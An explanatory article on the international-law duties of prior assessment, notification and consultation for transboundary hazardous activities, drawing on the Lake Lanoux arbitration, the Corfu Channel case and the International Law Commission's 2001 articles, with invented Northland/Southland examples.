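# Duties of prior assessment, notification and consultation for transboundary hazardous activities

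## What states owe one another before a risky activity begins

Before a state allows an activity on its territory that could significantly harm another state, international law requires it to assess the risk, notify the states exposed to it, and consult them in good faith about their concerns. It does not need their consent. Typical cases are a chemical works, a dam or a nuclear power station near a border. The state where the activity takes place is the *state of origin*, and a state likely to suffer harm from it is an *affected state*. Most states are both at one time or another, since a state that builds a factory upstream of one neighbour may well lie downstream of another.

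### Two freedoms in conflict

A state is free to develop its own land and resources as it chooses, but its neighbours are equally entitled to live on theirs without poisoned water or fallout from across the border. Robert Quentin-Baxter concluded in 1983 that there was "no simple formula" for reconciling the two (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). He was then leading work on the subject at the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law. One constant he found in states' behaviour was that a state where a danger arises owes other states a duty to contain it, if possible on terms they accept.

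Lawyers call this the duty of prevention. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, restated it in July 2025 in an advisory opinion on climate change. The Court traced the rule against transboundary harm to the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941 and repeated its modern form, which requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities under its jurisdiction that cause significant damage to another state's environment. "Significant" is usually read to mean more than detectable, but not necessarily serious or substantial.

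The duty arises from the risk, before anyone suffers harm, and the Court measures risk by probability and severity together. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore count as much as a routine discharge that is almost certain to do moderate damage. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary, expressly includes "ultra-hazardous" activities, which rarely cause harm but may cause grave harm when they do.

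An early ruling on the duty to warn other states arose after two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel on 22 October 1946. By the British count, the explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania must have known of the minefield, without requiring proof that Albania had laid it. Albanian forces closely watched the strait and had fired on ships there, and in a trial on a moonless night, experts at one of the coastal lookout posts could see and hear a blacked-out vessel.

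The Court held that this knowledge obliged Albania to notify shipping in general of the minefield and to warn the approaching warships. The judges accepted that a general notice might have been impossible if the mines had been laid only the night before. But a lookout reported the ships at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody tried to warn them. The Court held that Albania was responsible and had to pay compensation. One of its grounds was every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

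Albania's failure concerned an existing danger that its government knew about. Prior assessment goes further because it requires a government to find out what danger an activity would pose before permitting it.

### Due diligence

The duty of prevention is a duty of *due diligence*, because no government can guarantee that a storage tank will never burst. The state must make the best efforts that others can reasonably expect of it, and it is judged on its conduct, not on whether harm occurs. The idea is older than environmental law, and Ridings, in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces it to nineteenth-century practice on neutrality in war and on the protection of foreigners and their property.

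In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice explained what diligence requires. A state must have laws and permit procedures that cover private companies as well as public bodies, and it must apply and enforce them vigilantly. If a private plant causes harm across the border, the state is responsible for any failure of its own to regulate the plant, not for the company's conduct as such. The state must also seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, and use readily available safety technology. It may not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is still uncertain.

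The standard of care a state must meet rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, and may rise again when new knowledge appears. A wealthy state with well-developed institutions owes more than a poor one, although lack of resources gives no general exemption. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a state can be held to the standard only if it has power over the source of the risk and knows of the risk or anticipates it. The presence of a danger on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the government knew of it.

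This flexibility makes breaches harder to prove. McIntyre observes in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that the conduct expected of states can be uncertain in practice. A neighbouring state alleging that safety rules were too weak has to argue about engineering, budgets and what was reasonable at the time. It can much more easily show that no assessment exists or that it was not notified, which is one reason disputes so often focus on procedure.

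Lawyers also disagree about what due diligence is. UNIDIR lists three views: a general principle of law, an obligation in its own right, or a standard for judging how well a state has performed another duty. The International Law Commission took up the question as a separate topic in 2025 and has not finished it (*Due diligence in international law*, 2026). The disagreement matters less for hazardous activities, because the obligation there is the duty of prevention, and due diligence is the standard a court uses to judge how well a state has performed it.

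### Results, efforts and procedures

A treaty that forbids any discharge of mercury into a shared river imposes an obligation of result, and a single discharge breaches it however careful the government was. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a government that makes a proper effort to prevent harm commits no breach even if harm occurs. An obligation of procedure requires a particular step, such as carrying out an assessment or sending a notice.

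In practice, obligations of conduct and obligations of result overlap. The International Court of Justice cautioned in 2025 that the distinction is not strict and that neither type is automatically more demanding. Notification, for example, forms part of due diligence, which is a standard of conduct, but a state fulfils the duty only by sending the notice.

The Court also confirmed that procedural and substantive duties are linked, but that a state may have to answer for each separately. A government that permits a well-built plant without telling an exposed neighbour can therefore break the law even if nothing ever leaks. If a plant does explode, the government may still have broken no rule, provided it assessed the risk, notified and consulted its neighbour, and regulated the plant properly.

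The International Law Commission dealt with prevention and *liability*, which concerns who pays after an accident, in separate texts. It finished its articles on prevention in 2001 and its principles on the allocation of loss in 2006. It regarded prevention as the better policy because compensation often cannot restore what existed before an accident. For example, money may do little for a contaminated aquifer.

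### Which rules bind whom

International law has no legislature, so the force of a rule depends on where it comes from. Article 38 of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Court of Justice* lists what the Court applies. Treaties come first and bind the states that have joined them. *Customary international law*, which consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as law, binds states without a treaty. General principles of law come next, followed by judicial decisions and the work of leading scholars as "subsidiary means" of determining the rules.

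Customary international law governs a country with no relevant treaty. The International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to all states, including those outside the climate treaties. Custom is usually less precise than a treaty, which can set a deadline for replying to a notice or list the kinds of facilities that need an assessment. Custom tends to require only that states act in a "timely" and "appropriate" way.

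A judgment of the Court binds only the parties to the case, but other governments and later courts rely on its reasoning, and much of the law in this field has developed that way. An advisory opinion, which the Court gives at the request of a United Nations body, does not bind anyone. Its weight comes from the Court's standing when it describes rules that do bind. UNRIC's *Climate* (2025) reports that the judges were also unanimous in the climate opinion.

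The International Law Commission's drafts are not binding either. The United Nations General Assembly only "took note" of the 2001 articles, according to Pemmaraju. The drafts can still carry considerable weight in court. When the judges explained in 2025 why a state with a developed economy owes greater care, they quoted the Commission's commentary. But the Commission both writes down existing law and proposes improvements to it, so a provision in a draft is good evidence of custom only if states already act that way and accept that they must.

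The best-known statement of the duties to notify and consult is Principle 19 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 178 states adopted, by the United Nations' count. Under Principle 19, states must give "prior and timely notification and relevant information to potentially affected States" about activities that may have a significant adverse transboundary effect on the environment, and must consult those states "at an early stage and in good faith".

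States had not always been ready to endorse prior notice and consultation. At the 1972 Stockholm environment conference, a working group deleted a draft principle on "prior information" after Brazil objected, and referred it to the General Assembly, according to the drafting history in Global Health Rights' *Stockholm Declaration* (2014). Pemmaraju treats Principle 19 of the 1992 Rio Declaration as part of the response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. The Rio Declaration is not a treaty, but its wording on notice and consultation matches duties that the Court now treats as part of customary due diligence.

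### From the first look to monitoring

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A company wants to build a chemical plant in Northland, on a river five kilometres upstream of the border with Southland. The plant will store a toxic liquid in large tanks. Just across the border, a town of 60,000 people takes its drinking water from the river.

Northland's environment ministry begins with *screening*, a preliminary look at whether the project could cause significant harm. It considers how much of the liquid the company will store, how poisonous it is and how quickly the river would carry a spill to the town. The process may stop there if the ministry can reasonably rule out significant harm, but in this case the ministry cannot.

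The next step is an *environmental impact assessment* (EIA), a study of the plant's likely effects, which the ministry needs before it decides on the permit. Customary international law does not specify what an EIA must contain. The International Court of Justice has left that to each state's own law and permit procedures, provided that the contents suit the size and nature of the project and its likely impact, and that the state carries out the study with due diligence. For this plant, a serious assessment would estimate how often a tank might fail and how concentrated the spill would be when it reached the town's water intake. It would also have to consider other factories on the river, because their combined discharges may be harmful even if each alone is not.

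Northland then sends Southland a formal *notification*, with the findings and the technical information behind them. This is a communication between governments, so a press release from the company does not count. Southland's experts need time to read the material and reply, so Northland waits. Some rules forbid Northland to authorize or begin the project while a reply or talks are pending, which lawyers call a *standstill*. Without one, the company may start building before Southland has commented.

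If Southland has concerns, the two governments begin *consultation*. They must look in good faith for a solution both can accept, but they have no duty to reach one. Southland might ask for double-walled tanks and an alarm line to its waterworks. Northland might agree to the alarm and argue that a containment basin would hold a leak as well as a second wall would, at lower cost.

Northland still decides whether to refuse the permit, grant it, or grant it with conditions that reflect what it learned from Southland. *Monitoring* follows, through inspections and measurements for as long as the plant operates, because equipment ages and companies change their processes. If a tank fails and the emergency is likely to produce sudden harmful effects in Southland, a separate rule, Principle 18 of the Rio Declaration, requires Northland to notify Southland immediately.

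Real projects rarely follow these steps so neatly, and timing is a persistent problem. If Northland notifies Southland on the day the company first proposes the site, everything is still open, but Northland has little to tell it. Waiting for the finished assessment would make the notice far more informative, but by then the company may have bought the land and ordered the tanks. States may also disagree about whether the later steps apply at all. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence "sometimes" implies duties to notify and consult, where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the exchange is necessary to determine the right preventive measures. A state of origin that screens a project and finds no such risk will say that it owes its neighbour no notice, and the neighbour may learn of the project only when construction starts.

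If Northland meets its duties, Southland cannot stop the plant unless a treaty gives it that power. The tribunal in the 1957 Lake Lanoux arbitration rejected a general right of veto. In 2001 the International Law Commission likewise gave affected states a right to consult with the state of origin about managing the risk, but no right to block the project. Northland still may not treat the talks as a formality. Later disputes have largely been about what an affected state is entitled to when it can object to a project but not forbid it.

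## The Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957: why Spain had no veto

The rule against a veto owes much to a dispute over Lake Lanoux, which lies about 2,170 metres up in the French Pyrenees. Only French streams feed the lake, and its water runs into the River Carol, which flows through France for about 25 kilometres before entering Spain at Puigcerdà. The town owns a canal that draws on the river just above the border, and Spanish farmers relied on the Carol for irrigation.

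French engineers wanted to use the lake's height to generate power. Water sent north towards the River Ariège would drop steeply enough to drive turbines, but it would then flow to the Atlantic and never reach Spain. The final French plan used a dam to enlarge the lake from 17 to 70 million cubic metres. To replace the diverted water, a tunnel would carry an equal volume from the upper Ariège back to the Carol, above the intake of the Puigcerdà canal. Spain would receive as much water as before, but France would control the supply.

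### From compensation to full return

*L'affaire relatif à l'utilisation des eaux du lac Lanoux* (Sandonato de León, 2008) mentions that France planned in 1858 to use this water for an irrigation canal, but dropped the plan after protests from Spain and from French water users. The English report of the award, *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (Arbitral Tribunal, 1957), begins its account in 1917, when France was planning to divert the lake without returning any water. Spain asked for prior notice and a say in the decision. France promised notice in 1918, and in 1920 its foreign ministry even accepted that the matter could not be finally settled without Spain's agreement. The talks stalled in the 1930s and resumed in 1949, when a joint border commission agreed to leave things as they were until both governments decided otherwise.

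In 1950 Électricité de France, the state power company, applied for permission to divert the lake and offered to return all the water. The French government thought it owed Spain less. In May 1953 the French prefect told the governor of Gerona that France would return only what Spanish users actually needed, and invited Spain to claim compensation for the rest. Spain asked France to wait until a joint commission of engineers had met. France replied that it had no duty to wait, but that no work had begun or was imminent. In January 1954 France adopted the company's offer to return all the water.

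France now argued that it did not even have to notify Spain, because the river would be unchanged when it reached the border, but it kept negotiating. In December 1955 it offered a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres a year, a joint supervisory commission, and access to the works for a Spanish consular official. In March 1956 it added a reserve for very dry years and proposed to time the return of the water to suit Spanish farmers. The head of the Spanish delegation answered that Spain could not accept any plan that took the water out of its natural course, so there was no point discussing volumes. Spain had its own plan for generating power while keeping the water in the river basin, which Spain calculated would produce only ten per cent less energy.

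France then declared that it would resume its freedom of action, and construction restarted on 3 April 1956. That November the two governments submitted the dispute to five arbitrators under a general arbitration treaty they had signed in 1929. Sture Petrén, a Swedish ambassador, presided, and the other members included law professors from Madrid and Paris.

### Spain's case for consent

Spain relied mainly on the Treaty of Bayonne of 26 May 1866, which fixed the eastern part of the border, and on an Additional Act of the same date that dealt with shared waters. Article 11 of the Act required each side to give prior notice of works that might change the course or volume of a river used across the border, so that neighbours could lodge claims in time and the interests on both sides would be protected. Spain reasoned that notice would be of little use if the builder could go ahead regardless,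 and that Article 11 must therefore imply a duty to obtain consent. It also cited other articles, which referred to water flowing "naturally" and required officials on both sides to settle difficulties together.

Spain also made arguments from outside the treaty. It described the old customs of the Pyrenees, where communities on both sides had shared pastures by agreement. It cited river treaties that required consent, decisions of German, Swiss and American federal courts, and more than thirty legal writers.

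Spain also objected to the power the works would give France over the river. The Carol reached Spain by gravity, but after the works its flow would depend partly on French decisions. Sandonato de León explains that Spain feared France might cut off the supply if political relations worsened. Spain argued that this dependence would destroy the equality between the two states on which the 1866 treaty rested.

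### Why the tribunal refused

The arbitral tribunal ruled for France on 16 November 1957. It treated the water as interchangeable, so the legal question was whether the river would continue to meet people's needs, which it would if France returned as much water as it diverted. The tribunal then considered whether France still needed Spain's agreement.

The tribunal considered what would happen under a rule requiring consent if the two states could not agree. The state that would normally decide would lose its right to act because of the other's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". The tribunal called this a right of veto, which would let one state block another from exercising authority over its own territory. It would accept such a restriction only on "clear and convincing evidence". States had sometimes agreed to govern a territory jointly, but the tribunal regarded those arrangements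 as exceptional.

The tribunal found no evidence in Article 11 that France needed Spain's consent. It reasoned that a consent requirement would already have obliged France to tell Spain about the works, so the drafters would have had no reason to write a separate duty of notice. This inference is not conclusive, since later treaties that do require consent, such as those on imports of hazardous waste, also spell out a duty of notice. The tribunal's stronger point was that notice is useful even without a veto, because it gives landowners time to claim compensation and gives their government a chance to defend wider interests.

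The tribunal also concluded that no custom or general principle made the use of a river's power conditional on prior agreement. It pointed to the 1923 Geneva Convention on water power affecting more than one state. The first draft would have required the states to reach agreement, but the negotiators rejected this. The final text left each state free to build on its own territory within the limits of international law, and obliged the states concerned only to study a development programme together.

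The remaining issue was France's own promises. The tribunal gave little weight to the 1920 note, which concerned plans to divert much of the water without returning it. It also warned against relying on isolated phrases from long negotiations, in which governments often concede points they would not concede in court. It read the 1949 pledge as a temporary measure to let the engineers do their work, and held that the pledge had lapsed when their commission failed. More generally, it held that a state need not suspend a project because a neighbour disputes its legality, unless it has promised to do so. A state that goes ahead risks a court later finding it in breach.

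### What France still had to do

The tribunal rejected France's claim that a harmless project needed no notice. A state exposed to the effects of a neighbour's works is "the sole judge of its interests", and it may insist on notification if the neighbour does not offer it. Under the 1866 Act, at least, the state of origin could not avoid the duty to notify by deciding for itself that its project was harmless. France had given notice, so this finding did not affect the result.

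The tribunal distinguished Spain's rights, which France had to respect, from its interests, which France had to take into account even where no right protected them. For example, Spain had no right to a project designed around its agriculture, but France had to consider Spanish farmers' need for water in summer. France did not have to involve Spain in designing the works. If Spain proposed its own plan, France had to examine it, but could prefer the French plan provided it gave reasonable consideration to Spanish interests.

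Good faith also required the upstream state to seek to give the other side's interests "every satisfaction compatible with the pursuit of its own interests", not just to hear and note its protests. The tribunal listed conduct that could attract sanctions: breaking off talks without justification, abnormal delay, disregard of agreed procedures, and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

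Lawyers often quote a shorter version of this standard, that consultations must be genuine and "must not be mere formalities". The International Law Commission attributes those words to the tribunal in the commentary on its 2001 articles, but they come from the summary at the head of the English law report. The reasoning in the award does support them.

To decide whether France had met the standard, the tribunal looked at how France's position had changed. France had moved from compensation to partial return, then to full return, then to a guaranteed minimum and a timetable adapted to Spanish agriculture. Spain had refused to discuss the last offers. The tribunal added that the builder must give its neighbour's interests a reasonable place in the final plan even if the neighbour is intransigent, and it found that France had done so. The long record of concessions made this a fairly easy case.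 A government that began with a considerate plan and never changed it would be harder to judge, because a refusal to move can look the same whether or not the government has seriously considered the objections.

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal found that the project would not harm Spain. Spain had not alleged that the returned water would be polluted, warmer or chemically different. It had mentioned the danger of negligence at the sluice gates or a blocked tunnel, but had never argued that the risks were greater than those of similar works around the world. The tribunal therefore found no abnormal risk. It left open whether an upstream state may seriously harm a downstream one, since the question did not arise. Nor does the award decide whether a state needs its neighbour's consent for a plant whose failure could make the neighbour's territory uninhabitable.

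The two governments had asked only whether the works would breach the 1866 treaty and its Additional Act. The tribunal examined customary law mainly to help interpret those texts, although it stated its conclusion on custom in general terms. Two American lawyers, Laylin and Bianchi (1959), in *The Role of Adjudication in International River Disputes*, read the ruling as establishing only that a state needs no agreement to alter a river when it has satisfied a tribunal that the change will not harm its neighbours.

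The argument about paralysis also applies to dangerous projects, since a veto would block them just as it would safe ones. But the tribunal was thinking of arbitrary refusals. A government that objects because an accident could kill thousands of its citizens is not being arbitrary, so the case against giving it a veto is weaker.

One passage does deal with extreme danger, though of a different kind. Spain feared that France might one day cut off the water, and the tribunal answered that the law does not presume bad faith. It noted that cutting off the water would also dry out France's own farmland and invite reprisals along the whole border. It added that technology had given people many instruments that they could use for the common good or to break their promises. The risk of "evil use" had "so far" not meant that a state needed authorization from the states such instruments might threaten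 in order to possess them. The tribunal found no rule against a state putting itself in a position where it could seriously injure its neighbour by violating its obligations.

This statement described state practice in 1957, and the words "so far" allowed for change. It also concerned deliberate misuse. A presumption of good faith reasonably answers the fear that a neighbour will close a sluice gate on purpose, but it does not protect against a dam bursting by accident.

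### Arguments for and against a veto

The tribunal's position had support before 1957. The jurist H. A. Smith concluded in 1931 that river treaties "lend no support to the theory of an absolute right of veto", according to *The law of the non-navigational uses of international watercourses*, a 1986 report to the International Law Commission. Smith added that the treaties also undermined the opposite theory, absolute sovereignty, because they protected states from material injury by their neighbours. Judson Harmon, the United States attorney general, gave the best-known statement of that theory in 1895, after Mexico complained that American farmers were draining the Rio Grande. He advised that international law imposed no liability on the United States, but the government agreed in 1906 to deliver a fixed volume of water to Mexico each year.

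The International Law Commission defended the rule that an affected state has no veto in its 2001 commentary. The activities covered are lawful and usually matter to the economy of the state of origin. The Commission reasoned that if that state could not proceed after talks had failed, the affected state would have a veto in practice. A state of origin that goes ahead must still take its neighbour's interests into account, and the 2001 articles list factors for balancing the interests of both states.

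The main objection is that the rule favours the upstream state. France designed the works, decided whether to build them and would operate the gates, while Spain had only a right to be heard. Spain's proposed remedy, a requirement of agreement, would have shifted the advantage to Spain, which could then have blocked even a harmless project or demanded something in return for its consent.

Laylin and Bianchi preferred to let an independent third party decide such disputes. That way, an affected state could have its objection tested, and the state of origin would not face a stalemate that amounted to a veto. They believed that the 1929 arbitration treaty had "undoubtedly encouraged" the concessions over Lake Lanoux, because each government knew that a tribunal might award it less than it could get by compromise. That is plausible, though France also wanted to avoid offending Spain, and the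 two motives are hard to separate. Their argument also exposes a weakness in the rule, because an affected state has no veto and, if the two states have not agreed to any court or arbitration, no one to judge whether the other has consulted it in good faith.

### The 1958 agreement

Once the question of consent was settled, the two governments soon agreed on the details and signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* in Madrid on 12 July 1958. The agreement turned the main French offers of December 1955 into treaty obligations. Électricité de France had to return as much water as it diverted, and at least 20 million cubic metres a year. It also had to install an emergency outlet from the lake to the Carol in case the return from the Ariège failed. Measuring devices worked in pairs to improve accuracy and guard against the failure of either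 one.

A commission of three French and three Spanish members supervised the construction and then the flow. Spain could name an official at its Toulouse consulate who had free access to the installations at all times. France undertook to stop any breach and, where necessary, pay for the damage. Either government could take a dispute to arbitration under the 1929 treaty.

The original timetable had the company return each week's diverted water during the following week. In 1970 the governments adopted the commission's suggestion that the company start returning water each May and continue until it had returned as much as it had diverted, without reducing the flow in July or August. This was close to the seasonal arrangement that France had offered in March 1956 and Spain had refused to discuss.

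## The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention

The Lake Lanoux award left open what a state owes its neighbour when a project could cause a disaster. The International Law Commission worked on that question for more than two decades. In 1973 the UN General Assembly recommended that the Commission study harm from lawful activities separately from harm caused by breaking the law, and the Commission put the topic on its agenda in 1978. Its members disagreed for years about compensation, and in 1992 they decided to finish the rules on prevention first. Pemmaraju, who led the work from 1997, describes the result as a framework convention of 19 articles. The Commission explains each article in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

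### Which activities the articles cover

Under Article 1 and the definitions in Article 2, the articles apply to an activity that meets four tests. International law does not prohibit the activity. It takes place in a state's territory or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control. It involves a risk of significant harm to another state, and that harm would result from the activity's physical consequences.

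Limiting the articles to lawful activities helps the affected state, which can insist on notice and talks without first proving that an activity is illegal, and may still argue later that it is. A government's neglect of its duties under the articles does not make the activity itself unlawful, but the government may be responsible for the neglect. Early proposals were weaker. Pemmaraju writes that the first Special Rapporteur (the Commission member who leads work on a topic) suggested that failure to take a required step should give other states no right of action. His successor dropped that sentence but would have allowed a claim only if harm followed.

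The duties usually fall on the state in whose territory the activity takes place. Where there is no territorial link, they fall on the state with jurisdiction, such as the flag state of a ship on the high seas. A state that unlawfully occupies land also has these duties, because it controls what happens there. The harm must reach another state's territory or some other place under that state's jurisdiction or control. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, recalled this limit in a resolution. The duties therefore cover an oil slick that damages another state's drilling platform on the high seas, but not one that harms only the open ocean.

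The test of physical consequences excludes harm caused by monetary, social and economic policies. Without it, a government might have to notify other states before raising interest rates. The Commission required the activity itself to have a physical quality and the harm to result from that quality. Its example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles apply if the weapons could explode in storage and cause significant harm across the border. The danger that they will be used in a war does not bring the stockpile under the articles, because storing weapons does not mean that anyone will fire them.

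The Commission's stricter draft of June 2001 added that the harm must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final commentary omits those words but keeps the weapons example, so a decision to go to war still falls outside the articles. The deletion arguably leaves more room for mixed cases, such as a flood caused when a dam's operator opens the gates to save the dam.

Some participants wanted an annex listing the activities covered. The Commission decided against it because new technology would soon make a list out of date, and because the danger usually depends on how and where someone carries out the activity. States can still draw up lists in regional treaties or national laws.

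### Likely harm and unlikely disasters

Under Article 2(a), a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission drew on a 1990 European code of conduct on accidental water pollution, which defined risk as the combined effect of an event's probability and magnitude.

Three invented plants in Northland, all near the border with Southland, show how this works. The figures are also invented and cover only financial damage.

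| Invented plant | Possible accident | Chance per year | Damage in Southland | Average damage per year | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye works | Discharge ruins a season's irrigation | 1 in 5 | €10 million | €2 million | Yes |
| Pesticide plant | Toxic gas reaches a city | 1 in 100,000 | €50 billion | €500,000 | Yes |
| Paint warehouse | Fire pollutes farmland for a season | 1 in 100,000 | €10 million | €100 | No |

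The articles cover a dye works that is almost certain to have an accident causing significant transboundary harm within thirty years. They also cover a pesticide plant that will probably never have an accident, but where one would be disastrous. The word "includes" in Article 2(a) extends them to cases between these two extremes, such as a moderate chance of serious harm. The Commission excluded activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous, such as a paint warehouse with that level of risk.

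The Commission did not adopt a formula that multiplies the chance of harm by the damage, though this gives a rough comparison of risks. On that measure, the pesticide plant would rank no higher than a factory whose fumes cost Southland €500,000 every year, spread so thinly that nobody suffers significant harm. The Commission considers that neighbouring states have to tolerate such minor effects, but it did not take that view of a small chance of catastrophe.

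The Commission gave no figure for a "low" probability or for "significant" harm. To be significant, harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, property or agriculture, and that effect must be objectively measurable. But how much harm is significant is partly a value judgement, which can change as people learn more about a resource or come to value it more. Pemmaraju adds that the drafters did not think a uniform format for risk assessments was possible, since the evidence is often uncertain and standards differ between richer and poorer countries. A fixed number would also be hard to use in practice, because a company could aim for an estimate just below it, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 50,000 for a plant that has not been built.

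The Commission did not say whether a disaster can be too unlikely for the articles to apply. Northland could argue that 1 in 100,000 is negligible, and Southland would have no agreed number to cite in reply.

### What a government should have foreseen

The test of risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew, or ought to have known, when the activity took place. An accident that nobody could have foreseen does not show that the activity was risky in the legal sense. But a government is still bound by its duties even if it underestimated the danger or never considered it.

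Article 3 contains the general duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimize the risk. The Commission reads it as also requiring governments to keep looking for activities that carry such a risk, because a safe reservoir may become dangerous after an earthquake, and new research may reveal a weakness in materials that engineers once trusted. The commentary cites the Sandoz accident of 1986, which polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government accepted responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

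How much a government should be expected to know about a risk was controversial. Pemmaraju links the debate to the Bhopal gas disaster in India, at a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Developing countries did not want to answer for risks that only a foreign company understood. One proposal would have presumed that a state knew or could have known of such risks unless evidence showed otherwise. This did not satisfy developing countries, and the final commentary requires only that the state knew or should have known of the risk.

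### From assessment to continuing exchange

Article 6 requires a government permit for any activity the articles cover, including existing plants and major changes to them. Under Article 7, the government must base its permit decision on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. The company may carry out the assessment itself, but the Commission expects the state to designate an authority to evaluate it, and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The assessment must cover effects on people, property and the environment in other states. National law determines the rest of its content, as it does under customary international law.

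If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state of origin to notify the affected state and send it technical information, including both the raw data and its own analysis. The state of origin must also send relevant data that become available later, but Article 8 does not require it to commission new studies for the affected state. If it discovers only after the activity has begun that another state is exposed, it must notify that state within a reasonable time.

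Article 8 also bars the state of origin from deciding on the permit until the affected state has replied or the time for replying, which may not exceed six months, has run out. This standstill does not cover the consultations that follow. Article 9 requires the states to agree on a reasonable time frame for consultations but does not expressly forbid granting a permit in the meantime. However, a government that granted one in the first week would find it hard to claim that it was consulting in good faith.

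Either state can request consultations under Article 9, even if only to clear up an ambiguity in the notice. To explain good faith, the Commission quotes the International Court of Justice's 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. The Court held that negotiations are not meaningful when a party insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it".

Article 11 applies when a state has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity in another state, the state of origin, may endanger it. It can ask the state of origin to apply Article 8, and must explain its grounds in writing with supporting documents. If the state of origin still thinks it owes no notice, it must give documented reasons within a reasonable time. If those reasons do not satisfy the other state, that state can require prompt consultations. During the consultations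 it can also ask the state of origin to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Article 9 has no equivalent provision for a state that did receive notice.

The Commission describes the request under Article 11 as a call for a "second look", which does not imply that the state of origin acted wrongly the first time. It asks for a "serious and substantiated belief" because the procedure may lead to a suspension of the activity. That is reasonable, but it puts the affected state in a difficult position, because the government that has not sent a notice usually holds the best evidence about the activity.

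Once the activity is under way, Article 12 requires both states to exchange relevant information in a timely manner. It sets no fixed schedule, and the duty can outlast the activity, for example where a closed nuclear plant leaves waste behind. Articles 13 to 15 cover informing the public, secrecy and equal access to courts.

### The equitable balance of interests

Article 9 directs the states to seek a solution based on an equitable balance of interests, and Article 10 lists six factors for striking that balance. The list is open, and the Commission did not rank the factors because their importance varies from case to case. The Commission cited a 1927 German judgment in a dispute between German states over the Danube, which compared the injury to one state with the advantage gained by the other.

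Suppose that Northland and Southland apply the six factors to the invented pesticide plant, which will cost €400 million to build:

- (a) The degree of risk, and the means of preventing, reducing or repairing the harm. A sealed building around the gas tanks would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Nobody could repair the worst of the damage afterwards.
- (b) The importance of the activity to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm. The plant would employ 800 people and supply most of Northland's farms, but a release could empty a Southland city.
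- (c) The risk to the environment, and the means of preventing the damage or restoring the environment. Scientists disagree about how long the chemical would remain in Southland's soil.
- (d) Willingness to share the costs of prevention. The sealed building would cost €40 million, and Southland offers to pay €10 million of it.
- (e) The plant's economic viability in relation to those costs, and the alternatives. The company could still make a profit after paying for the building. It could also build farther from the border, or use a process that does not require it to store the gas.
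- (f) The standards that the affected state applies at home, and regional or international practice. Southland has a similar plant with no sealed building.

Northland might calculate that the building would reduce the average damage by €450,000 a year, or €13.5 million over thirty years, which is far less than the building would cost. Southland could reasonably reply that an average is a poor guide to a loss that would come all at once. It could also point out that Article 3 requires Northland to minimize the risk, which the Commission defines as aiming to reduce the possibility of harm "to the lowest point". The Commission says that prevention should not cost so much that the activity becomes unviable, but the building would not cost that much.

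Southland's own plant weakens its position because Southland is asking for more than it requires at home. The Commission does not treat that as decisive, particularly where the state of origin is highly developed and has stricter standards of its own. Southland's offer of money may help. In principle the operator or the state of origin pays for prevention, but an affected state sometimes contributes to get more protection than the state of origin has to provide. A permit conditional on the sealed building, or on a safer process, would be a reasonable outcome. If the building cost €200 million, either side could rely on the same six factors.

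Factor (c) also involves precaution. The Commission refers to Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Northland therefore could not delay soil protection merely because the scientists disagree. Principle 15 does not by itself require Northland to refuse the permit, and it does not determine how much to spend on an uncertain danger.

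Precaution also means reviewing old decisions as knowledge improves. The Commission cites the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo power plant, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia had planned on the Danube under a 1977 treaty. The Court told the parties to "look afresh" at the plant's environmental effects. It did not accept that the uncertain ecological danger entitled Hungary to end the treaty.

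If consultations fail, Article 9(3) lets the state of origin go ahead, without prejudice to the affected state's rights, but it must still take that state's interests into account. The Commission calls this duty a measure of "self-regulation". It reasons that after consultation the state of origin at least knows its neighbour's concerns and is better able to respond to them.

### Who judges the balance

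Critics can object to this "self-regulation". Because the articles assign no weights to the factors, Northland can stress jobs and Southland's lax standards, give little weight to a remote disaster, and declare the result equitable. During the drafting, some States raised a related concern, wondering whether the duty to negotiate a balance of interests diluted the duty of due diligence. According to the Commission, the Special Rapporteur replied that the balance defined the obligation in a mutually acceptable way and did not subtract from it.

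On that reading, Article 3 sets a minimum that Northland cannot bargain away. Even if Southland refuses to contribute anything, Northland must take appropriate measures at its own expense or the company's. The duty to consult in good faith further limits what Northland can do. But both standards leave a wide range of defensible decisions, and they constrain Northland less when no outsider has the power to apply them.

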